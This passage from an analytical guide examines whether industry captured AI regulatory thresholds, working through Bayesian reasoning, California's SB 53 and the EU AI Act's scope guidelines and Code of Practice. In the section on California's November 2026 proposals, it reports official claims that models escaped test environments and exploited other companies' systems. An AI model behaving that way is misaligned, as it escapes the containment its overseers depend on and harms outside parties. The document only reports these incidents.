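Published criticism also supports both higher thresholds and broader coverage. In 2026, Sexton cited projected growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, which supports a higher threshold if the law is meant only for the frontier. In 2025, Ball objected that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which suggests that some rules cover too little.

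An analyst can therefore check whether the reason officials give for a change supports that change. If they say they raised a threshold because smaller models have become more capable, the analyst should look for another cause, since that reason supports a lower number or a different metric. If they say too many ordinary models now exceed the threshold, that is a reason to raise it. The stated reason should also account for the size of the change, since an expert who recommends regular updates has not endorsed a hundredfold increase.

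Independent experts can also be wrong, or can adopt the industry's framing of the problem. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. The check on recent funding that applies to non-profits should apply to experts too.

### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule shows how much a set of clues should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is

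odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (probability of the clue if there was capture / probability of the clue if there was not)

A clue that is about equally likely in both cases hardly changes the odds, however striking it looks.

Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.3 that industry captured a threshold. General arguments about incentives, such as Dickinson's, belong in this starting figure. The analyst then finds that business sent most of the detailed submissions, which has a probability of 0.9 if there was capture and 0.8 if there was not, because firms with a lot at stake make submissions in both cases. The threshold also moved in industry's favour, which has a probability of 0.8 if there was capture and 0.5 if there was not. These numbers are illustrative.

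We can imagine 1,000 such thresholds and assume, for now, that the two clues are independent, meaning that within each column the make-up of the file doesn't affect the chance of a favourable move.

| | Capture | No capture | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thresholds | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| Those with a business-heavy file | 270 | 560 | 0.33 |
| Those that also moved in industry's favour | 216 | 280 | 0.44 |

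People who allege capture from a consultation usually cite a business-heavy set of submissions and a threshold change that favoured industry. The first raises the probability of capture by only about three percentage points. Even with both, capture is still less likely than not.

Now suppose the analyst makes one further finding that is five times as likely with capture (a probability of 0.25) as without it (0.05). The analyst would make this finding for 54 of the 216 thresholds with capture and 14 of the 280 without. The probability of capture rises to 54/68, or about 0.79.

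Such a finding would have to be hard to explain innocently. For example, a regulator's technical staff might write a memo advising against a higher threshold because it would miss a dangerous model, and the regulator might then meet that model's developer and raise the threshold without new evidence. Another example is an internal company document that contradicts what the company told officials about its model's abilities. An exemption that fits a single developer and has no safety rationale might also qualify, like the odd truck limits in Texas and Louisiana. An email in which a company suggests wording that officials later adopt is weaker evidence, because officials also copy wording they find useful.

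The calculation goes wrong if the clues depend on each other. For example, a deliberately strict first draft will prompt more letters from business and also tend to move in industry's favour later, even without capture. Suppose such drafts raise the probability of a favourable move after a business-heavy file, when there is no capture, from 0.5 to 0.6. The bottom row of the table then has 216 thresholds with capture and 336 without, and the probability of capture falls from 0.44 to 0.39.

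Counting the same clue twice distorts the estimate more. If two newspapers report the same leaked memo and the analyst treats the reports as separate findings, the probability rises from 0.79 to 0.95 without any new evidence. Likewise, if twelve firms all wanted a higher threshold and got it, that counts as one clue, because officials made only one decision.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 0.1 would reach 0.17 after the first two clues and 0.5 after the further finding, while someone who began at 0.5 would reach 0.64 and then 0.9. Reporting such a range is more honest than reporting a single number. The arithmetic also cannot settle what the public interest requires, so two analysts may agree on every fact and still disagree about capture because one thinks the higher threshold was better for the public.

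### Is the standard too strict?

Some critics think a standard this demanding lets real capture go unproved. Carpenter says most of the criticism has come from what he calls the "regulatory left". He and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases because they need to show intent.

The critics' best argument concerns unplanned influence. Kwak's theory of "cultural capture" is that regulators come to favour an industry because they identify with its people, defer to their status or want to stay on good terms with them. In an interview with ProMarket, he called it "an outcome more than a strategy". Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to any other kind, so officials who had absorbed the industry's outlook without any deliberate effort by the industry would not count as captured, even though the harm to the public could be just as great.

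US Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and former US Representative James Leach note in *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that capture is hard to detect and doesn't require an explicit deal, because an official may simply hope for a well-paid job in the industry. Prevention may do the most good while capture is still mild or before it has led to a disaster, and waiting for complete proof could mean not acting until after the disaster.

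A looser standard has problems too. In a study of transport rules, Susan Webb Yackee inferred capture when an industry participated disproportionately over a long period and consistently influenced the results, at least if this went against the wishes of other political actors. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if business had won its arguments legitimately. He also warns that critics who allege capture can avoid having to show why a policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of the industry.

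Without a stated account of the public interest, both regulation and its absence could count as capture. For example, one contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book treats the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over capture by the industry. But Wallach points out that the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation in the following decade, and that it is easy to see this as an attempt to keep out new competitors.

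The strict standard is therefore the right one for a public accusation, but evidence that falls short of it does not show that an industry is innocent. In the example, the analyst would fail to find the further finding for 162 of the 216 thresholds with capture and 266 of the 280 without, so an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of capture only from 0.44 to 0.38. Such a search is weak evidence because the records are often incomplete.

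A 0.38 probability of capture can justify a cheap response. Suppose capture of a threshold would cost the public 100 million dollars, and a 2 million dollar independent review would undo half of that harm. The review is worth paying for if the probability of capture is above 4 percent. Publishing officials' meetings with developers would probably cost even less. Repealing the law on the same evidence would be much harder to defend, because the law may be working as intended.

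Whitehouse has proposed an inspector general to look for capture across the US government. In ProMarket, Carpenter called this a good start, because inspectors general have the investigative powers needed to trace industry influence, though he worried that they were already too busy. Chesterfield and colleagues have developed 33 behavioural indicators that researchers could use to study cultural capture without having to prove that anyone planned it.

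An analyst can also report each part of the standard separately. The evidence might show that a developer sought a higher threshold and influenced the decision, and that the new figure exempts two dangerous models, but not that the developer knew this. That finding is serious even if nobody calls it capture. Carpenter himself has suggested that the word may have lost much of its meaning.

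## A worked case in California

California's SB 53 is a good case for trying the whole procedure because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded what changed between drafts and reproduced letters from both sides. The committee analysed the bill in July and September 2025.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The thresholds go back to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars, and a new state board could have changed its scope by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

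Newsom then asked a Working Group led by three academics and policy experts for advice. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than a hundred comments. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, civil-society groups wanted more attention to job losses, surveillance and equity, while industry wanted clear standards and warned against discouraging open-source development. Some commenters addressed scope directly, including Arnold and Bernardo (2025), whose *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* praised the draft for recognising that different AI policies need different criteria for inclusion.

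The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), advised using compute thresholds only as an easy first filter, if at all. It called thresholds based on the developer's size "generally undesirable" because small companies can build risky models, and a company-wide threshold might cover large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. The group also wanted a way to change both the metrics and the threshold values.

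In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The compute threshold stayed at 10^26, but the rules for developers above it changed twice in two months.

| Version of SB 53 | Revenue under $100 million | $100–500 million | Over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
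| With the committee's amendments, 16 July | No duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Full duties, with audits from 2030 |
| 5 September 2025 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties, without audits |

The committee added the $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. It noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure, citing a proposal the company had published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic was not yet on the committee's list of supporters, so a count of the positions listed in July would have left out the one company whose figure had apparently gone into the bill.

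The September version raised the revenue threshold for full duties from 100 to 500 million dollars. It also gave basic duties to developers with less than 100 million dollars in revenue, which the July amendments had exempted completely. These developers now had to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. People who describe only the higher threshold leave out this second change. Firm D in the earlier example, with a model above 10^26 and revenue of 300 million dollars, went from full duties to basic ones, while a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue went from no duties to basic ones.

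The choice of starting point also affects how much the opponents seem to have won. The September version dropped the audits that the committee had added in the July amendments, so on audits it differs from the amended text but not from the text of 8 July. The committee had also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50, and the September version kept the lower figure.

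### Who supported and opposed the bill

The committee's September register contains 65 entries. The table categorises them mostly from their names, so a few of the smaller organisations may be in the wrong row.

| Type | Support | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developer | 1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| Other companies and investors | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade and business associations | 0 | 4 | 5 |
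| Labour unions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities and academic centres | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil society | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 4 | 5 |

Opponents make up 14 percent of the entries. Industry's share is only 25 percent even if every company and association is counted, and some of those companies supported the bill. Civil society dominated numerically, but legislators narrowed the bill to meet the objections of the nine associations. Arguments for capture usually start from a high proportion of industry submissions, and anyone who relied on that measure here would have seen no warning sign.

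The register is a poor guide to which companies were behind the positions. The Chamber of Progress, an outright opponent, has Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members, according to CPO Magazine, but none of the four appears under its own name. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are also missing, although both stated their views elsewhere. A news story, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom to argue, without naming the bill, that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with the state's rules. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers suggested that such state bills might violate constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce.

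These positions can be compared with the predictions based on stakes, but the test is weaker because the outcome is already known.

| Group | Prediction | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, far above both thresholds | Cares about the duties, not the exact revenue figure | Supported the bill and praised its exemptions for smaller companies | Fits |
| OpenAI, also a large developer | Tries to limit duties that overlap with other laws | Asked for credit for meeting federal or European standards | Fits |
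| Associations with large developers as members | Concentrate on the duties | Mostly did, but also objected to exempting small developers | Partly fits |
| Developers with revenue of $100–500 million | Ask for a higher revenue threshold | None identified on the register | Untested |
| Safety groups that sponsored the bill | Ask for broad coverage | Defended the 10^26 threshold and promised no burden on smaller companies | Does not fit |

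Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Complying would therefore have cost it little. Anthropic also said the bill would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Its support fits both self-interest and concern about risk, but its praise for the small-company exemptions counts against the theory that it wanted to burden small rivals.

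The associations' position is harder to interpret. In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". An association of large companies would oppose size exemptions if it wanted to burden small rivals. But the Working Group had given the same advice, and the associations quoted it. They may also have made the argument just to weaken support for the bill.

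### What the opponents asked for and what they got

The same coalition had sent a detailed letter in July, so its requests can be coded against the later text.

| Feature | The coalition's request in July | Later text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | No alternative figure | 10^26, unchanged | Not disputed |
| Metric | Model risk and capability instead of size | Compute, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Refused |
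| What counts | Original developers should not answer for changes made by others | The law counts changes "the developer applies" | Partly granted |
| Exemptions | Leave out publicly available information and harm to which a model did not materially contribute | Both left out | Granted |
| Updating | No unchecked power for the Attorney General to redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology recommends and the legislature decides | Granted |
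| Duties | Less detail, whistleblower protection that doesn't define contractors as employees, an intent standard for false statements and 60 days to correct violations | Less detail, no whistleblower protection for contractors at all, an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and no correction period | Mostly granted, and exceeded on contractors |

The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". They include the higher revenue threshold, the removal of audits and of the Attorney General's power, and a cut in the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to one million. All 13 favour the opponents because the committee set out to list ways the bill had narrowed. The list leaves out the new basic duties for the smallest developers, which had to be found by comparing the texts.

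The revenue threshold is the change people are most likely to cite as a favor to industry, but the coalition didn't ask for it in its letters. In July, the coalition was responding to a version with no revenue threshold, and it warned against using spending on compute as a proxy for risk. In September, it objected to the 500 million dollar threshold because smaller developers were left out. Someone else may have asked for the increase in private or in a letter the committee did not reproduce, or legislators may have chosen it as a compromise. The legislators' emails and calendars from August 2025 would be the best place to look.

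The change to the Attorney General's power is much easier to trace. The text of 8 July let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The coalition objected and suggested that annual review by a legislative committee might work better. Two months later, the text no longer included this power and left the decision to the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

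It's less clear who will benefit. The Attorney General could have raised the thresholds as well as lowered them, and was already barred from adding poorly resourced developers or those far behind the frontier. Now any change requires a new law, and a fixed threshold covers more models every year. The change the coalition won may therefore leave the law broader than it would have been if a regulator could adjust the thresholds. The public would lose out if more efficient training let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations and the legislature was slow to respond.

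Coders need to check requests against the right draft. One opponent's letter criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the July text set its threshold in operations, and the $100 million training cost test was in a different bill, SB 1047. A coder who relied on the letter alone would have recorded the removal of the cost test as a success for the opponents, although the test was not in this bill.

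### Influence, but not proof of capture

The committee's explanation is unusually direct evidence of influence, because an analyst doesn't have to infer the influence by matching requests to outcomes. The committee, which handled the bill, wrote that legislators had narrowed it in response to the opposition, and every registered opponent was a business association. However, the explanation covers the list as a whole and doesn't show which opponent obtained which change.

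It also doesn't show why legislators gave way. They may have found the objections convincing, wanted to avoid a fight, or feared a second veto. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. This supports the claim that the lobbying came first, but the order would be the same if legislators had been honestly persuaded.

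Capture also requires a loss to the public. The statute's stricter duties are meant for "well-resourced" developers. A company with 300 million dollars in revenue that can afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations arguably meets that description, so reducing its duties looks like a small departure from the law's purpose. But the committee named no such company, and there may not have been one. Extending basic duties to developers with less revenue was a change in the other direction.

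The removal of audits is better evidence of pressure. Commenters on the Working Group's draft had pointed out that few qualified outside evaluators existed and that the field lacked standards. The committee accepted this in July and delayed audits until 2030. Dropping them altogether went further than the argument supported, since a shortage of auditors in 2025 justifies only a delay. But the record doesn't show whether audits were removed to secure the governor's signature, as a concession to the associations, or both.

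The later careers of people who shaped the policy are also worth recording. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Working Group's three leaders, as now working at Anthropic. One of the guide's advisers, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports. A later job is weak evidence about earlier decisions. In this case, the Working Group had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, but Anthropic proposed one three weeks after the final report.

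All these were positions on a bill, not comments on a rule, so legislators did not have to answer them. The register records only which side each organisation took, so an entry may represent a ten-page letter or a single sentence. The committee reproduced only a few letters, with cuts, and warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments. The American studies that link commenters' shares to final rules therefore offer little guidance on how to read the 65 entries.

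The case against strong capture is fairly good, because California had no comparable law before and the largest developers now have duties they can't drop at will. Weak capture remains possible, but to establish it an analyst would need evidence of how legislators chose the revenue figure and why they removed the audits.

### The 2026 consultation on the definitions

The Department of Technology's yearly review is closer to an ordinary consultation. Its response form closed at the end of May, but as of early December 2026 the Department appears to have published neither the responses nor the report due by 1 January 2027. People outside the Department can't yet tell how many companies responded or what they wanted.

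The statute's list of stakeholders omits civil society, but the drafting history suggests this was not a favour to industry. The same list was already in the 8 July text, where it specified whom the Attorney General was to hear. At that point, advocacy groups were sponsoring the bill and the coalition had not yet sent its objections. Legislators apparently moved the list to the Department when they moved the task there. The omission could still affect whose responses get attention, so a reader may want to check how the final report treats advocacy groups.

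A less noticeable addition, on federal definitions, may matter more. Under the July text, the Attorney General would have had to take similar federal thresholds into account. According to the California Department of Technology, the law now requires the Department to "align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation" where that is consistent with the law's purposes. A company can therefore affect California's definitions by lobbying Congress. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its July 2026 tests, the Department would have to consider replacing the $500 million threshold with one based on three years of revenue and AI spending.

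That duty applies only to adopted federal definitions, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If the Department recommends the bill's figures in December and explains that it had to align with federal law, that explanation will be wrong. The Department could still copy the figures because it thinks they are sensible.

### What to record before the report appears

The Department's form presented the current definitions without proposed replacements, so change can only be measured against current law. A reader who wants to judge the report fairly should write down several things before seeing it.

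| Record now | Reason |
|---|---|
| The three current definitions and an estimate of which developers each one covers | To measure any change by the companies it would free or add |
| A prediction for each developer near a threshold | To keep self-interest from explaining every possible request afterwards |
| Positions taken elsewhere, such as Anthropic's June 2026 framework and the coalition's 2025 letters | To see whether a submitter asked the Department for something different |
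| The text and status of federal bills | To check any claim that alignment was compulsory |
| A public records request for the responses, attendance at the Department's information sessions and officials' calendars | To count submitters and find contacts outside the form |
| The results that would count against capture | To stop every outcome from looking like proof |

The last row needs the most thought because several likely recommendations could be explained without industry influence. Raising the compute threshold would exempt some developers, but it would also fit the statute's instruction to keep the definition of "frontier model" at the frontier. If the new threshold exempted only models well behind the leaders, it would be weak evidence of industry influence. If it exempted a model that independent testers had found dangerous, the Department would need a much stronger justification.

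Counting only AI revenue instead of total revenue would be a more revealing change. It would help large, well-resourced companies that earn most of their money outside AI. The Working Group worried about covering established firms that were merely exploring AI, but that concern barely applies here because a company's revenue matters only once it has started training a model above 10^26.

A recommendation to add a capability test would match both the coalition's 2025 request and the committee's stated intention that the Department be able to look beyond compute and revenue. The analyst would have to see who would pass or fail the new test before deciding whether it made the law looser.

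The Department's recommendation and the legislature's decision will both come later, and each needs its own row in the file because legislators can ignore the Department's proposed changes or adopt others. If companies expect the legislature to make the final decision, they may have put little effort into the form and saved their arguments for 2027.

### The November 2026 proposals

The state may change the law's scope in another way before it revises any of the numbers. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, the state's Government Operations Agency released recommendations it had prepared with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies,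 require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

If "all AI companies" is meant literally, as it appears to be, developers would have safety duties whether or not they crossed 10^26. The threshold might still be used to assign extra duties, since the proposals also call for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which the state would have to define. Companies just above the current thresholds would then have less to gain from raising them and more reason to argue over the baseline standards. The Department's form closed more than five months before the announcement, so the responses can't show what anyone thinks of this plan.

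The proposals would also restore and strengthen the outside checks that legislators removed from SB 53. Newsom's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. Mine safety followed a similar pattern, with politicians becoming stricter after accidents. If the legislature enacts independent testing in 2027, the concession on audits will have lasted less than two years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that industry consistently gets its way. If the same associations object and legislators drop the requirement again, this second case will make Carpenter and Moss's demand for a repeated pattern easier to meet.

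## A worked case in the European Union

In 2025 the European Commission oversaw two documents on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Its guidelines explain which models the AI Act covers, and a Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. A compute threshold in the guidelines rose tenfold between the draft and the final text, but the Commission has not published the responses it received. About 1,000 people took part in drafting the Code, and the main dispute is about meetings that most of them could not attend.

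### A tenfold rise, but not at the frontier

The AI Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk also have stricter safety duties. The Act gives no compute figure for the lower level, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, had to choose one.

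In April 2025 the AI Office proposed in a working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), that models should count as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July, raised the threshold to 10^23. The law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that fewer models will therefore count as general-purpose than developers had expected.

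Even the higher figure, 10^23 FLOP, is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold that triggers the stricter duties, so the change relieved no developer of duties for a frontier model. It can't be evidence that industry captured the EU's frontier threshold, though a headline about a tenfold increase could easily give that impression.

The other parts of the definition did not all become looser.

| Feature | April working paper | July guidelines | Direction |
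|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Looser |
| What the model generates | Text or images | Text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt | Mostly stricter |
| Legal effect | A presumption that the developer can rebut | An indication, with exceptions in both directions | Unclear |

The officials explained how they chose each figure, so it is possible to check their reasoning. They started from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law. It treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". To turn this into a compute figure, the officials estimated the training compute of four existing models, which they did not name. For three of them they relied on either the hours of chip time or this standard approximation, and for model A they used both:

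training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Model A, for example, has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

| Model in the April paper | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^22? | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| B (language) | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 | No | No |
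| C (language) | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| D (images) | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission explained that non-commercial groups, such as academics, had trained the examples below 10^23 only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. That would rule out A, B and C and leave only D, which is just above the new threshold.

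The explanation may be wrong about C. Its parameter count and training data match the figures that Microsoft, a commercial company, published for its Phi-3-mini model. But keeping C would have made little difference. The geometric mean (the average on a scale of powers of ten) of all four models is 2.7 × 10^22, which rounds to 10^22 to the nearest power of ten. The geometric mean of C and D alone is 9.5 × 10^22, which rounds to 10^23. The size of the increase therefore fits the reason given for it.

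It is more debatable whether the reason is a good one. The Act's test is whether a model can do a wide range of tasks, which doesn't depend on who trained it. The Commission's argument was about universities, but a model just like A now falls below the threshold even if a company trains it. The guidelines do allow a model below 10^23 to count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally capable.

Public records don't show whether companies asked for the change. The AI Office invited responses from developers, civil society, academics, independent experts and public authorities between 22 April and 22 May 2025. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the guidelines but neither the responses nor a summary of them, and no breakdown of the respondents appears to be public. The Commission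 also took advice from its pool of outside experts and showed an earlier version to member states on 30 June, so the idea to drop the research models could have come from any of these sources.

Without the responses, an analyst can only predict who would have wanted the change. Developers whose models all fall between 10^22 and 10^23 gained the most. They are probably small companies and research groups. Large developers may have wanted relief for their smaller models, but they still have the same duties for their main ones.

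### The 10^25 threshold has not moved

The relevant threshold for frontier models is still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission has considered changing it. In September 2025 the Commission was about to tell member states of a plan to update the figure, according to the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Independent experts also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's working groups.

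In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. The Commission had made no commitment by April, when Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The EU amended the AI Act in May, but mainly to deal with practical problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU does not appear to have set a new threshold since.

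So far, no one who wanted a higher threshold has succeeded in getting it. The best-documented requests came from governments, so an analyst who read only companies' submissions would miss them. France and Germany may have been passing on what their own companies had told them, but evidence of that would appear only in national records.

The threshold can also become looser in practice without any change to the number, because developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The test is whether a model is among the "most advanced", and the Commission says in its guidelines that this is not a fixed level of ability. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2025 might therefore escape the stricter duties if a company trained it in 2027. The developer has to supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards it has added. But the Commission decides each case after an exchange with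 the developer, without public consultation, so an analyst would have to request the decisions.

Compliance also depends heavily on what developers report. In November 2026 three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about things like compute. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, as Uuk reported. If nobody can check how much compute a developer used, the developer may gain more from reporting a low estimate than from lobbying for a higher threshold.

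### How the Code was drafted

The Code of Practice is voluntary and covers transparency, copyright and the management of systemic risk. Andrews explains in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in another way. The Code determines much of what happens to a developer above the 10^25 threshold, but it doesn't set the threshold.

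The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the drafting process. The AI Office invited people to take part in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the opening meeting on 30 September. The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they wrote the drafts. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. Companies that develop general-purpose models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs because they were the "main addressees" of the Code.

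A researcher's request for documents, published on the website AsktheEU, shows roughly how many written responses the Commission holds.

| Version | Date | General feedback forms | Extra forms from one working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 354 | None listed |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 229 | 150 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 158 | 107 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

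The number of general forms fell by more than half between the first and third drafts. Some participants may have stopped commenting because they were satisfied, and others because they ran out of time or concluded that commenting was pointless. If most of those who stopped were small organisations, industry's share of the comments rose over the drafts. Checking this would require the names on the forms.

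Getting those names has been slow. The researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked for documents in December 2025 to study which civil-society groups took part and what they contributed. In February 2026 the Commission proposed that he limit his request to 15 documents. The Commission holds about 1,000 feedback forms on the drafts, plus 427 submissions from an earlier consultation, so 15 would be about 1 percent of the file. Carvalho objected that the limit had no specific basis in EU law and would make his research much less useful. The Commission later sent him three replies with attachments.

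### The claims of privileged access

In spring 2025 two groups that monitor corporate lobbying and campaign on it, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, published an investigation of how the Code was drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, some of them confidential. The groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to obtain a much weaker Code.

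Many of the sources were anonymous, and both groups campaign against corporate influence, so it is worth checking which claims have support elsewhere.

| Claim | Source | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs | The investigation | The Commission's description of the process confirms it |
| Other participants did not receive the minutes, despite a promise | Unnamed insiders | The Commission had promised transparency about the workshops, and the records request mentions five sets of workshop minutes |
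| Others had to submit questions in advance, vote on them and stay muted | Unnamed insiders and a named participant from the rights group Article 19 | The Commission's description says participants could comment during meetings |
| Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, and heard that only minor changes were still possible | The same participant from Article 19 | None found |
| Leading US companies had private meetings and saw the latest text before others | A separate article by a former Commission official and a policy researcher | None found |

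The last claim comes from *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). It is the most serious of the five, because a company that sees the latest text can object to exact wording while everyone else is commenting on an old draft. Nemitz had just retired from a senior post at the Commission and may have known people who saw this happen, but he and Oueslati don't explain how they know.

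Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels". His claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, which the Commission itself had announced. A better defence would have been that the chairs needed information from the developers, such as how they test their models. The chairs do not appear to have answered the investigation publicly.

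Some critics saw reasons for the arrangement. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that it could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission included it while giving developers direct access. The American studies of early contacts found that separate meetings are common in other rulemaking too.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

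The investigation also raised questions about the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. They were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of several model developers. CEPS's corporate members include Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

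How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. According to insiders, they organised meetings, collected questions and sometimes reviewed or summarised the written comments before they were used in drafting. A biased summary could change what the chairs learned from hundreds of forms, and counting the forms would not reveal it. The investigators reported no biased summaries. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two organisations did not reply. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

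By early June 2025 the two groups had turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, according to the groups, the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

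No decision on the complaint appears to be public. The Ombudsman later listed three ongoing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none is about the consultants. One concerns the Code, but it began with a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about energy reporting. An analyst should record the consultants' complaint as "no known outcome", because the Ombudsman has not confirmed the conflict of interest and does not appear to have rejected the claim.

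### Two provisions across the drafts

The clearest change in the treatment of systemic risk concerns discrimination. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft required developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which included nuclear risks and large-scale illegal discrimination, but only to consider other risks. Google and Microsoft both argued for moving discrimination to the group that developers only had to consider, and their papers used identical wording. The chairs made that change in the third draft.

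Civil-society organisations wanted the opposite. In an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, they objected to making measures against fundamental-rights abuses voluntary and to leaving the assessment to companies that build products on the models. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to her with similar concerns.

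The companies therefore got what they asked for, and their critics did not. The timing is also consistent with industry influence, because the companies commented on the second draft and the change appeared in the next one. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, as the investigators concluded, or that both copied from a trade association. In either case, their two requests should count as one.

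However, the companies had a respectable legal argument. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can discriminate too, so a reader with no stake in the matter could reach the companies' conclusion. The definition also lists negative effects on fundamental rights, which supports the critics. The Act allows either choice, so its text can't explain why the chairs changed their minds between December and March.

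Politics had also changed in those months. The new Commission was promising simpler rules, and at a Paris summit in February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. The chairs were independent, but the Commission and the member states had to assess their text.

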